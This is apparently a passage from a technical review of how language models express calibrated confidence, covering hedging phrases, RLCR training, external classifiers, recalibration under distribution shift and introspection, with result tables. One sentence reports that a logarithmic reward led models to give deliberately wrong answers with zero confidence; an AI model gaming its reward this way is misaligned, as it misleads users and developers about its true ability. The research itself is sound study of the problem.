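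The language models in the study are now old. GPT-4o, choosing from 12 phrases, had an ECE of 0.22 on TruthfulQA, and the phrase map cut it to 0.10. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, its ECE rose from 0.07 to 0.08. The phrase map did about as well as Platt scaling applied to the average meaning of each phrase, and it has the same weakness. After correction, GPT-4o's Brier score on TruthfulQA was 0.21, only slightly better than the 0.23 or so it would have scored by stating 35%, its actual accuracy, for every answer.

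Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, adjust the confidence expressed in whole answers instead of single phrases. Three small language models estimate how confident an answer sounds. Platt scaling corrects the average of their estimates, and a program looks up the five hedges whose usual meaning is closest to the corrected value. Another model then rewrites the answer using those hedges. So a fixed map can handle wording after all, provided that models turn the words into a number and the corrected number back into words.

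This method cut a version of ECE by 38% to 43% on average across five open models and three sets of questions. The reductions were 45% to 59% when the starting signal was agreement between 20 samples instead of the confidence the original answer conveyed. Maps fitted on one dataset also reduced the error on the other two. But the three models that scored the rewritten answers had also set the meanings of the hedges, which makes the test easier than one with human readers. The method is designed for answers to single questions, not for paragraphs with many claims.

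### Calibrating the reader's forecast

Long answers need a definition of calibration that does not start from a single score. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition on the forecasts people make after reading the text. For example, a doctor asks a model for a clinical note, reads it, and later forecasts the answer to a question such as which condition the patient has, perhaps giving 60% to condition A and 40% to condition B. The model is linguistically calibrated for that doctor if forecasts made this way are calibrated.

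In symbols, let $z$ be the text, $x$ the later question, and $f_a(x,z)$ the probability that the reader gives to answer $a$. One version of the definition requires that, for every answer $a$ and every probability $\beta$,

$$\Pr\bigl(a \text{ is the right answer} \mid f_a(x,z) = \beta\bigr) = \beta.$$

A stricter version of the test checks the whole forecast, and a weaker one checks only the answer the reader thinks most likely. The text can contain any number of claims, worded in any way, because the test applies to the reader's forecasts rather than the sentences. Band and colleagues also show that a reader with calibrated forecasts can correctly work out the average loss from each possible action and choose the action with the lowest.

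They trained Llama 2 7B in two stages on TriviaQA questions that another model had rewritten as requests for a paragraph. The first stage, summary distillation, gave the model some ability to express doubt. Llama first wrote many paragraphs in reply to the same request, and a stronger model merged them into one, attaching a confidence to each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% gave another, the summary might call the first very likely and mention the second as a possibility. Llama was then trained to write such summaries directly from the request. This method extends the agreement targets described earlier from single answers to whole paragraphs.

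The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes a paragraph, a reader uses it to forecast the answer to the original question, and the reward is

$$R = \ln f_{a^*}(x,z),$$

where $a^*$ is the right answer. This is the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest when the paragraph leads the reader to the true probabilities.

The logarithmic reward in the previous section encouraged models to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, because it scored a model's confidence in whatever answer the model chose to give. That strategy fails here because the question is fixed. If a paragraph leaves out the right answer, the reader gives that answer no probability, and the model earns the worst possible reward.

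Asking people for a forecast at every training step would be far too slow, so Band and colleagues built a substitute reader from two small models. One lists the answers a paragraph suggests, and the other assigns each a probability. Both learned to copy the forecasts of a larger language model. Because the probabilities might not add up to 100%, the reward includes a penalty for any difference from that total.

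The tests used a large language model and, on TriviaQA, paid humans as readers. None had played a direct part in the reinforcement learning, and all were told to ignore what they already knew. The main comparison was with a Llama model trained by reinforcement learning to include the right answer in its paragraph, with no reward for expressing doubt. Readers of the calibrated model's paragraphs had clearly lower ECE, and their forecasts were at least as accurate. Results for human and simulated readers matched closely. The forecasts also covered a wide range of probabilities, so the low ECE did not come from giving everything the same middling confidence. The second training stage improved both calibration and accuracy over the first.

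The advantage with the simulated reader carried over to new subject matter in Jeopardy questions, SciQ and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions written by experts. The trained model's ECE was comparable to GPT-4's under several kinds of prompt, although GPT-4 was far more accurate, so a weak model can convey its confidence about as well as a much stronger one.

Band and colleagues then asked for biographies of 500 people, a task the model had not trained on, and checked every factual claim against Wikipedia. The calibrated model again had lower ECE, and its claims were more often right. Band and colleagues attribute some of the gain in accuracy to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. Hedging can still mislead readers. In a biography of Rory Byrne, a Formula 1 car designer, the model wrote that it was uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland, but he was born in South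 Africa.

*LoVeC* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make a model attach a confidence score to each sentence of a long answer. A false sentence does not count as an error if its score is low. Using scores avoids the question of what "probably" means, and the method does not need a reader to forecast anything. But a sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one, and a single score does not show the reader which to doubt.

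### Training against a listener

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models using a simulated listener that accepts or rejects each reply instead of giving a probability. For each of 10,000 trivia questions, Mistral-7B wrote ten replies. A second copy of the model judged whether each reply sounded acceptable, with the answer itself blanked out so only the tone and surrounding detail could influence the decision.

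The training then ranked replies by whether they were right and whether the listener accepted them. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected tied for the top rank, followed by right answers that it rejected, then wrong answers that it accepted. This ranking rewards the model for sounding convincing when right and unconvincing when wrong, so it mostly trains discrimination. Unlike a proper scoring rule, it does not reward the model for distinguishing a 70% chance of being right from a 90% chance if the listener would accept the answer in both cases.

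Across three base models, training raised AUROC, measured on the listener's judgements, by an average of 20.7 points and lowered ECE by 7.8 points. In a small test with five people and fewer than 80 questions per model, participants accepted 32 wrong answers from the original Mistral model and 17 from the trained one. The number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30.

The trained Mistral model also declined to answer about 25% of the questions, up from under 1%, although no training example contained a refusal. On TruthfulQA, which was not used in training, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%, while the share that gave any information fell from 99% to 90%. When the model was right, it often sounded more authoritative and added more detail. For example, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as the reason for its 100% confidence after correctly naming the month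 of the attack.

### Calibrated for which reader?

If calibration is a property of the reader's forecasts, the same text can be calibrated for one reader and not for another. Suppose that claims a model calls "likely" are right 70% of the time. The model is underconfident for a reader who takes "likely" to mean 60% and overconfident for one who takes it to mean 80%. A reader can also correct for a model's overconfident wording. A doctor who has learned that claims this model calls "certain" are right 60% of the time will forecast 60%, in effect applying a fixed map from the model's words to probabilities, and by this definition the model is then calibrated for that doctor.

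The reply is that wording conveys no particular probability until someone interprets it, so every test of wording assumes a reader. Studies that use a survey to convert phrases to numbers assume the average respondent. Band and colleagues' definition makes the choice of reader explicit, and a developer can test the same model with several kinds of reader. The developer can exclude the doctor's private correction by specifying a reader who takes the words at face value.

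I find no reason in this objection to abandon the definition, but it does limit what the experiment established.

Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of their model's statements are percentages, which different people interpret similarly. The close match between human and simulated readers may therefore not hold for phrases such as "fairly sure". When readers disagree about what a phrase means, no training can make it calibrated for all of them, so the model would do better to write a number.

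### Hedges that match the model's own uncertainty

Another standard compares the wording with the model's own uncertainty instead of with the facts. The model's internal confidence in a claim here usually means the agreement between repeated samples. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, score a response with $N$ claims as

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\,\mathrm{dec}_n - \mathrm{conf}_n\bigr|,$$

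where $\mathrm{dec}_n$ is how decisive claim $n$ sounds to a judge model and $\mathrm{conf}_n$ is the internal confidence, both between 0 and 1. They average the scores so that every level of internal confidence counts equally. A model that always sounds certain then gets about 0.5, since its score at each level is simply the confidence itself.

Without instructions to express doubt, the 16 models tested averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 across ten datasets. Choosing the best of several simple prompts for each dataset raised the averages only to 0.50–0.62. More elaborate prompts, which told the model to reflect on its own confidence, improved the score by up to 61%.

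Wording that faithfully reflects a model's confidence can still mislead. If a model makes the same mistake in every sample, "certainly" matches its confidence even though the claim is false. Liu and colleagues found that faithfulness and ordinary calibration were only weakly related for most models.

Training improves faithfulness more than simple prompts do. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, 2025) sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions, measured how far each answer agreed with the others, and added a hedge to match. For example, they added "likely" to answers with 55% to 70% agreement. They then fine-tuned the model on its own hedged answers, without an answer key. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo model's faithfulness score rose from 0.52 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 for a prompt asking for hedges. The fine-tuned model also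 scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of questions, and accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

The method works on short answers, and its hedges can be awkward when the model's confidence is low. When asked who directed a film, the trained model replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. This wording matches the model's uncertainty, but it reads more like a denial than a tentative answer.

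All these scores depend on how people, or models standing in for them, interpret a hedge. But a model might use hedges consistently in its own way, so that "perhaps" always went with the same internal confidence, even if readers would expect a different one. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this on 13 models and 11 datasets. For each phrase, they averaged the model's internal confidence across sentences containing it, then checked whether that average held elsewhere.

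For GPT-5, the average was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 0.08 and 0.12, probably because its phrases hardly differed in meaning. Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order across datasets, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27.

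The confidence behind a phrase also varied with the difficulty of the task. For 10 of the 13 models, it correlated at 0.47 or more with the model's accuracy on the dataset. Models therefore tended to be more confident when they said "I think" on easy questions than on hard ones, so a reader who had learned what the phrase meant on one kind of question could not rely on that meaning for another.

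## Which kind of calibration holds up better on new tasks?

The questions that users ask usually differ from those a developer used to fit or train a correction, a difference researchers call distribution shift. Under this shift, confidence can stop ranking right answers above wrong ones, or it can still rank them well but be too high or too low overall.

Suppose a model states 80% confidence in half of its answers to history questions and 40% in the other half, and both figures match its accuracy. On law questions it again states each figure half the time, but only 50% of the first group and 10% of the second are right. Its ECE rises from zero to 0.30. Its AUROC hardly changes (0.71 on history, 0.74 on law), so its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. A developer who grades 100 law answers from each group can estimate each group's accuracy with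 a standard error of 5 percentage points or less. Replacing the stated 80% and 40% with those estimates then removes most of the calibration error.

If the model were instead right 30% of the time in both groups, the map would assign 30% confidence to every law answer. ECE would again be close to zero, but the confidence would be useless for choosing between answers, no matter how many answers the developer had marked. Fixing a ranking requires new information about each answer, which usually means training a classifier, or the model itself, on the new task.

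A change in accuracy is enough to spoil the level, because ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence $\bar c$ and accuracy $\bar y$:

$$\mathrm{ECE} \ge |\bar c - \bar y|.$$

If a calibrated model's accuracy falls by 40 points from one task to the next and its average confidence falls by only 10, its ECE on the second task is at least 0.30. The predictor that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia had a similar calibration problem on arithmetic. A fair comparison therefore gives each method the same number of answers from the new task, marked right or wrong.

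### RLCR and external classifiers on unfamiliar datasets

Damani and colleagues compared trained-in calibration with external classifiers when neither had any labels from the new tasks. The trained-in method, RLCR, rewards right answers and subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence. The other methods took their answers from a model rewarded only for being right and estimated confidence separately. One used a second 7-billion-parameter model that read the question and the full response and predicted whether the answer was right. The researchers trained one version of this classifier with negative log-likelihood as the loss and another with squared error. They also tried a linear probe on the answering model's last layer, and the average probability of the answer's tokens, which needs no training.

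After training on HotpotQA, they tested every method on six other datasets: TriviaQA, SimpleQA (obscure facts), CommonsenseQA, GPQA (graduate-level science), and the mathematics sets MATH-500 and GSM8K. After training on mathematics, they tested on five other datasets, including HotpotQA. "Home" in the table means test questions of the kind used in training.

| Training | Source of confidence | Home: ECE | Home: AUROC | New: ECE | New: AUROC |
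|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA | Classifier, log-likelihood | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | Classifier, squared error | 0.09 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| HotpotQA | Probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | RLCR with warm-up | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
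| Mathematics | Classifier, log-likelihood | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | Classifier, squared error | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | Probe | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | Token probability | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

RLCR had a lower ECE on new datasets than any external method, but only slightly lower than the better of the two classifiers: 0.21 against 0.24 after training on HotpotQA, and 0.25 against 0.27 after training on mathematics. A developer could not have counted on picking the better classifier, though, because it was the log-likelihood version after HotpotQA and the squared-error version after mathematics. The other version had an ECE of 0.33 in both cases.

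The classifiers ranked familiar mathematics answers better than plain RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, but they had no such advantage on new datasets.

RLCR with a warm-up stage had the lowest ECE on new datasets, 0.18. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 500 of its own solutions, each followed by an analysis of its weak points from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy on the new datasets was 43.8%, however, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. Much of this gap arose because the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt to warn against this raised accuracy to 49.8%, but ECE rose to 0.21 and AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Part of the warm-up's apparent advantage may therefore have come from misplaced numbers that were easy to recognize as wrong.

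The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The next table breaks down the results after HotpotQA training for RLCR and the log-likelihood classifier.

| New dataset | Accuracy of RLCR model | ECE: RLCR | ECE: classifier | AUROC: RLCR | AUROC: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
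| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

RLCR's lead in ECE depends entirely on SimpleQA. Across the other five datasets, the classifier's average ECE is 0.16 and RLCR's is 0.18. RLCR's lead in AUROC is more consistent, since it is ahead on all six datasets, although the differences on GPQA and MATH-500 are within the margin of error. There is therefore better evidence that RLCR's confidence still separates correct from incorrect answers on new tasks than that it still matches the actual accuracy.

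RLCR was mostly underconfident on CommonsenseQA and mostly overconfident on SimpleQA. On CommonsenseQA, only 8.7% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.087 of its ECE of 0.30. On SimpleQA, only 12.1% of its answers were right, so underconfidence can account for at most 0.121 of its ECE of 0.34. The model's confidence evidently changed less between datasets than its accuracy did. Lowering confidence everywhere would help on SimpleQA but hurt on CommonsenseQA, so each dataset needs its own correction.

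Even a small local sample can give a better Brier score than RLCR's confidence. If a user ignored RLCR's confidence and gave every answer in a dataset the same confidence, equal to the model's accuracy $p$ on that dataset, the Brier score would be $p(1-p)$. Averaged over the six datasets, this is 0.17, compared with RLCR's 0.21. Estimating $p$ from $n$ marked answers would raise the expected score only by a factor of $1 + 1/n$, or 2% for fifty answers.

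Giving every answer the same confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to doubt, so it makes sense to keep RLCR's ranking and refit the overall confidence level on data from the new task. Damani and colleagues don't report such a refit for RLCR or the methods they compared it with. They also didn't apply a fixed recalibration map to the token probabilities, which ranked HotpotQA answers better than RLCR did (0.72 against 0.69) and were off there mainly in their overall level.

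The comparison is fair for a developer who has no marked answers from the new task, except that the confidence scores were for different answers, because RLCR changes how the model answers as well as how it states its confidence. After HotpotQA training, accuracy on the new datasets was 56.2% for the RLCR model and 53.9% for the model whose answers the classifiers scored.

RLCR also produced better calibration than rewarding correct answers alone when the researchers trained two other models on HotpotQA. On new datasets, OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.20 with RLCR and 0.48 with the correctness reward alone. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 0.17 and 0.29. Surprisingly, Qwen3-8B's ECE with RLCR was higher on HotpotQA, at 0.23, than on the new datasets. The researchers did not test classifiers with these two models.

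Even without labels, a developer can sometimes detect that a model's confidence level is off. If a question has only one right answer, the model's confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 100%. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages. For RLCR, the totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On new datasets they exceeded 100%, but by less than the totals for the model rewarded only for right answers.

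### What gives RLCR its lead?

Part of the trained model's lead seems to depend on writing about its uncertainty. When the researchers told it to skip its written analysis of what might be wrong with an answer, its ECE on new datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly worse than the better classifier's 0.24. But this model had been trained to write the analysis, and one trained from the start to state its confidence directly might do better. The results without the analysis don't include AUROC, so it is unclear whether the model got worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones or whether only its overall confidence level became less accurate.

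Damani and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why RLCR transfers: the model reasons about uncertainty, and its accuracy keeps improving during training, so its stated confidence has to keep adapting. They also point out that the same network solves the problem and judges the solution, so the judgement can draw on whatever the network computed while solving it.

To check whether the written analysis contains useful information, they trained more classifiers, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Some were given RLCR responses with the analysis but without the stated confidence. Others were given responses from the model rewarded only for right answers, which contain no analysis. The analysis helped the two smaller classifiers but not the largest, which could apparently get the same information from the solution. This test used only HotpotQA questions, so it does not show whether the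 analysis helps on new tasks, where RLCR had its lead.

In another experiment, which is more informative about transfer, they started from the model already trained for right answers and trained only its analysis and stated confidence, using the squared-error penalty. This model also writes about its uncertainty, learns by reinforcement learning, and uses one network for both answering and stating confidence. Yet on new datasets its ECE was 0.25 and its AUROC 0.57, almost the same as the external classifier's 0.24 and 0.58.

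Training the calibration in was therefore not enough to make it transfer better than an external classifier. Unlike the RLCR model, this one did not learn to answer and to judge its answers at the same time. That fits the idea that the judgement becomes more robust when the answers being judged keep changing during training. Damani and colleagues also suggest that earlier training for right answers may have left the model's outputs with too little variety for further reinforcement learning to work on. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The exact penalty mattered much less, since RLCR with a logarithmic score also had an ECE of 0.21 on new datasets and an AUROC of 0.67.

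### Fine-tuning on several subjects

Trained-in calibration might transfer better to new tasks if the training set is broader. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B on a mixture of MMLU-Pro (college-level multiple choice), GSM8K and TriviaQA. They set confidence targets much as Hager and colleagues did, using a fitted curve to convert the agreement between sampled answers into a probability of being right. They added some noise to these probabilities to keep the models from memorizing a handful of values, then trained the models to give the most common answer with the resulting confidence.

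They tested the models on new questions from the same datasets and from three unfamiliar ones: TruthfulQA, MetaMedQA (medical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). The table shows GPT-4.1-mini before and after training on the mixture.

| Test questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
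| TriviaQA | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (new) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench (new) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The gains on familiar datasets are very large, partly because calibration was so poor to begin with. Before training, the model mostly stated 85% to 95% confidence, so an ECE of 0.75 on GSM8K means it got most of these school mathematics problems wrong, presumably because it answered without working through them first. Accuracy barely changed with training, so the higher AUROC did not come from better answers.

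The confidence ranking improved slightly on every unfamiliar dataset, though the gain on LegalBench was not statistically significant. The confidence level became more accurate on two datasets but less accurate on TruthfulQA, and the average ECE fell only from 0.22 to 0.19. One likely reason is that the targets were based on how often the model was right at each level of agreement on the training datasets, and that relationship can differ on other datasets. For example, most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while this version of TruthfulQA has two, so the same share of agreeing answers may not mean the same chance of being right.

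Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models to compare two questions and pick the one they were more likely to answer correctly, which tests ranking without numerical ratings. Training on either rating or comparing mostly didn't help with the other, as it should have if a model used one internal estimate for both. After training on comparisons alone, GPT-4.1-mini's ratings on the unfamiliar datasets had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.69 and 0.58, no better than before. After training on ratings alone, its comparisons improved only on MetaMedQA, where its score rose from 0.66 to 0.74.

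Training on both tasks at once gave the best ratings. ECE on the three unfamiliar datasets was 0.13, 0.15 and 0.15, and AUROC was 0.76, 0.79 and 0.66. Llama-3.1-70B's ratings also ranked answers better after the combined training, but its comparisons were no better than after training on comparisons alone. Training on varied subjects also helped. GPT-4.1-mini models trained to compare questions from only one dataset showed little or no improvement on the other two.

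The main results compare each model only with itself before training, so they offer limited evidence for choosing between training and post hoc recalibration. The obvious comparison would be a Platt map fitted to the model's original confidence on the same training questions and then applied to medicine and law. Such a map could not have raised AUROC, but it might have corrected the overall level of confidence as well as training did.

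### When some answers from the new task are available

A developer with some marked answers from the new task can keep the old training's ranking of answers and refit only the overall level of confidence. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* with an external classifier, which they made by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on eight models' answers to MMLU questions. The classifier's input was the question, the full response and the name of the model that wrote it. It predicted "yes" or "no" for whether the response was correct, and the probability of "yes" was the confidence.

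The researchers then used this classifier on TriviaQA answers and compared it with one trained on TriviaQA from the start. The local map was a spline fitted on 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 answers.

| Source of confidence | ECE on TriviaQA | AUROC on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True), no training | 0.155 | 0.839 |
| Classifier trained on MMLU | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| Classifier trained on MMLU, plus local map | 0.031 | 0.896 |
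| Classifier trained on TriviaQA | 0.023 | 0.895 |

The classifier's ranking of answers carried over completely, and almost all of the remaining error was in its overall level of confidence, which the local map corrected. The map also raised the accuracy of the classifier's yes-or-no predictions from 82.8% to 84.4% by moving some answers across the 50% line. This equals the accuracy of the classifier trained on around 10,000 marked answers from TriviaQA.

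Transfer was much worse in Damani and colleagues' experiment, where a log-likelihood classifier trained on HotpotQA had an AUROC of only 0.57 on TriviaQA. The two experiments used different models, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the training questions may explain some of the gap. MMLU covers many subjects and, like TriviaQA, mostly tests general knowledge. On HotpotQA, a classifier could learn to check whether the supplied paragraphs contained the answer, which doesn't help on TriviaQA questions because they come without any text. However, RLCR was trained on the same HotpotQA questions and still reached 0.73 on TriviaQA, so the training questions can't be the whole explanation. Xiao and colleagues also had the advantage that P(True) ranked the answers well before any training.

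External classifiers may transfer better to a new model than to a new kind of question. Xiao and colleagues tested their MMLU classifier on MMLU answers from Phi-3-mini, a model it had not been trained on. Its ECE was 0.017 and its AUROC was 0.876, slightly better than the 0.026 and 0.853 of a classifier trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers.

A fixed map carried over from other questions has the opposite problem from a local one, because it imposes a level that may not fit. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, set out to solve this by training the temperature and the model's weights together. Their method, CALM, gives every token $y$ in the vocabulary its own temperature $\tau_y$ and its own shift $l_y$, so that a token with logit $z_y$ has the probability

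$$f(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_y/\tau_y + l_y)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i/\tau_i + l_i)}.$$

Training pursues two nested goals. The inner goal is that of ordinary fine-tuning: adjust the weights to make the reference answers likely, given the current temperatures and shifts. The outer goal is to choose temperatures and shifts that maximize the entropy of the predictions on held-out questions,

$$H = -\sum_y f(y \mid x)\,\ln f(y \mid x).$$

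Entropy is highest when all options are equally likely, so the outer goal discourages overconfidence, while the inner goal keeps the model from assigning every option the same probability. Solving the nested problem exactly would take far too much computation for a large model, so the researchers approximate it with a few ordinary gradient steps.

The outer objective is computed without the correct answers, which should keep the temperatures from overfitting to one dataset but also means it can't be used to detect when confidence has fallen too low. The method therefore suits models already known to be overconfident, and the researchers chose their four models partly because they were poorly calibrated.

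The main test used Alpaca, a set of general instructions, for training and measured expected calibration error (ECE) on a mixture of four multiple-choice benchmarks. The last column comes from a separate test that fitted a single temperature on 1,000 questions from that mixture.

| Model | No correction | Temperature carried over | CALM carried over | Temperature fitted locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
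| Llama-3.1 | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 |

The temperature carried over from Alpaca improved calibration for two models and worsened it for the other two, with an average ECE of 0.17. CALM did better on three of the four. But a local temperature beat CALM on all four without changing the models' answers, whereas CALM lowered Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. Training CALM on the target mixture instead of Alpaca gave a worse ECE for both Llama-3.1 (0.175) and Mistral (0.253). CALM's results for these two models also varied considerably between training runs.

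Training a correction into the weights does not always make it transfer to new tasks. Jin and colleagues also tested an earlier trained-in method, calibration-aware fine-tuning. When carried over from Alpaca, it had an ECE of at least 0.17 on every model, which was worse than no correction for Vicuna and OLMo-2. It also did worse than no correction on free-form answers when they trained on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, using agreement between samples as the confidence. The average calibration error there was 0.085 with no correction, 0.067 with CALM and 0.111 with calibration-aware fine-tuning, even though the researchers had tuned calibration-aware fine-tuning separately for each model.

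### Recalibrating a model after training

A fixed map can repair the level and training can improve the ranking, so a developer can use both. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* tests this combination on seven models. Its training method, DART, fine-tunes a model while discouraging changes to its hidden states, except along a few directions that distinguish ambiguous sentences from clear ones. The researchers compared DART models with the original models and with models given ordinary fine-tuning. They then added fixed maps to all of them, fitting each map on held-out questions from the dataset under test.

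The TruthfulQA results are the most relevant because TruthfulQA was a new task for the trained models, which had been fine-tuned only on MMLU questions. The trained and untrained models also received the same kind of local recalibration map. When confidence was taken from token probabilities, the maps alone removed much of the calibration error. Fine-tuning often further improved a score that combines calibration with usefulness for decisions, but the gains from the maps and fine-tuning were not always additive. Any advantage a trained model keeps after both models receive a map probably comes from ranking its answers better by confidence or answering more accurately.

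The gains were generally smaller for verbalized confidence, the number a user would read. On Llama-3.3-70B, DART improved the combined score for stated percentages on MMLU but not on TruthfulQA, so in this case the benefit did not transfer.

Forecasting is another demanding test because its questions are about events that have not happened yet. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of the field, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that an external calibrator outperformed fine-tuning designed for forecasting. The calibrator reads text and outputs a mixture of probability distributions, so it can reorder forecasts. According to the survey, it learns from crowd forecasts as well as from outcomes. Crowd forecasts add valuable information, so the training data may explain the result as much as the choice between an external correction and fine-tuning does. Xu and colleagues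 call for a comparison with the same data, model and computing budget, and warn that otherwise fine-tuning may get the credit for removing a distortion that a simpler calibrator could have fixed.

If a developer has no marked answers from the new task, the fair comparisons are those by Damani and colleagues and by Jin and colleagues, because every method had to carry over what it had learned. The better trained-in methods had a modest advantage in these comparisons, though RLCR's advantage was more in ranking answers by confidence than in getting the overall level of confidence right. If the developer has a few hundred marked answers, the fairest test is the one on TruthfulQA, where every model gets a recalibration map fitted to the new task. Fine-tuning helped in that test when combined with the map but could not replace it. None of these studies fitted such a map to both RLCR and an external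 classifier, so we don't yet know whether RLCR's better ranking would be worth the extra training once both had the right level.

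## Does a trained model consult its own uncertainty, or learn which questions are hard?

On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR's confidence ranked answers better than an external classifier's did. One possible reason is that the model has privileged access, meaning information about its own correctness that an outside observer lacks. For example, its internal activity might differ between recalling a fact and inventing a plausible one. But a model can also learn calibrated confidence without this information, because it can learn from graded answers which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. An outside observer can also see what kind of question is being asked.

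Suppose two models each know the birth years of half the composers on an obscure list, but not the same half. Anyone who has seen their past results can give every answer 50% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. Identifying which composers a particular model knows requires information about that model. Good calibration is therefore consistent with a model consulting its own uncertainty or having learned which questions are hard, and most of the studies below instead measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

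Researchers can test these explanations by comparing two models. They mark which questions model A answered correctly, then train both A and another model, B, to predict those marks. If A has useful private information, it should predict its own successes better than B does. If only visible signs of difficulty help, B should do just as well.

### One model predicting another

Binder and colleagues used this comparison to test for introspection, knowledge a model draws from its own internal states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Binder's team found that models trained on their own behaviour predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models could, though often only in simple settings.

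Later results conflict on whether a model has an advantage over other models in predicting or explaining its own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how each of them behaves, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations written by other models did, even stronger ones. Access to their own reasoning may have given some models this advantage, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, had it too.

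Introspection is less likely to show up in a model's predictions of whether its answers are correct than in its predictions of its own behaviour, because even perfect knowledge of its internal states would not establish whether a fact it remembers is true.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, each to predict both its own correctness and the other's on MMLU questions. In one version, the predictor was given only the question and the name of the model whose answer it was predicting. In the other, it was also given that model's full response.

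| Predictor | Model it predicts | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | AUROC, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | Itself | 77.6% | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Itself | 83.1% | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These two figures are not very informative, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always predicted success would do equally well. AUROC is more informative, and Qwen also scored slightly higher than Llama on it when predicting Llama's success.

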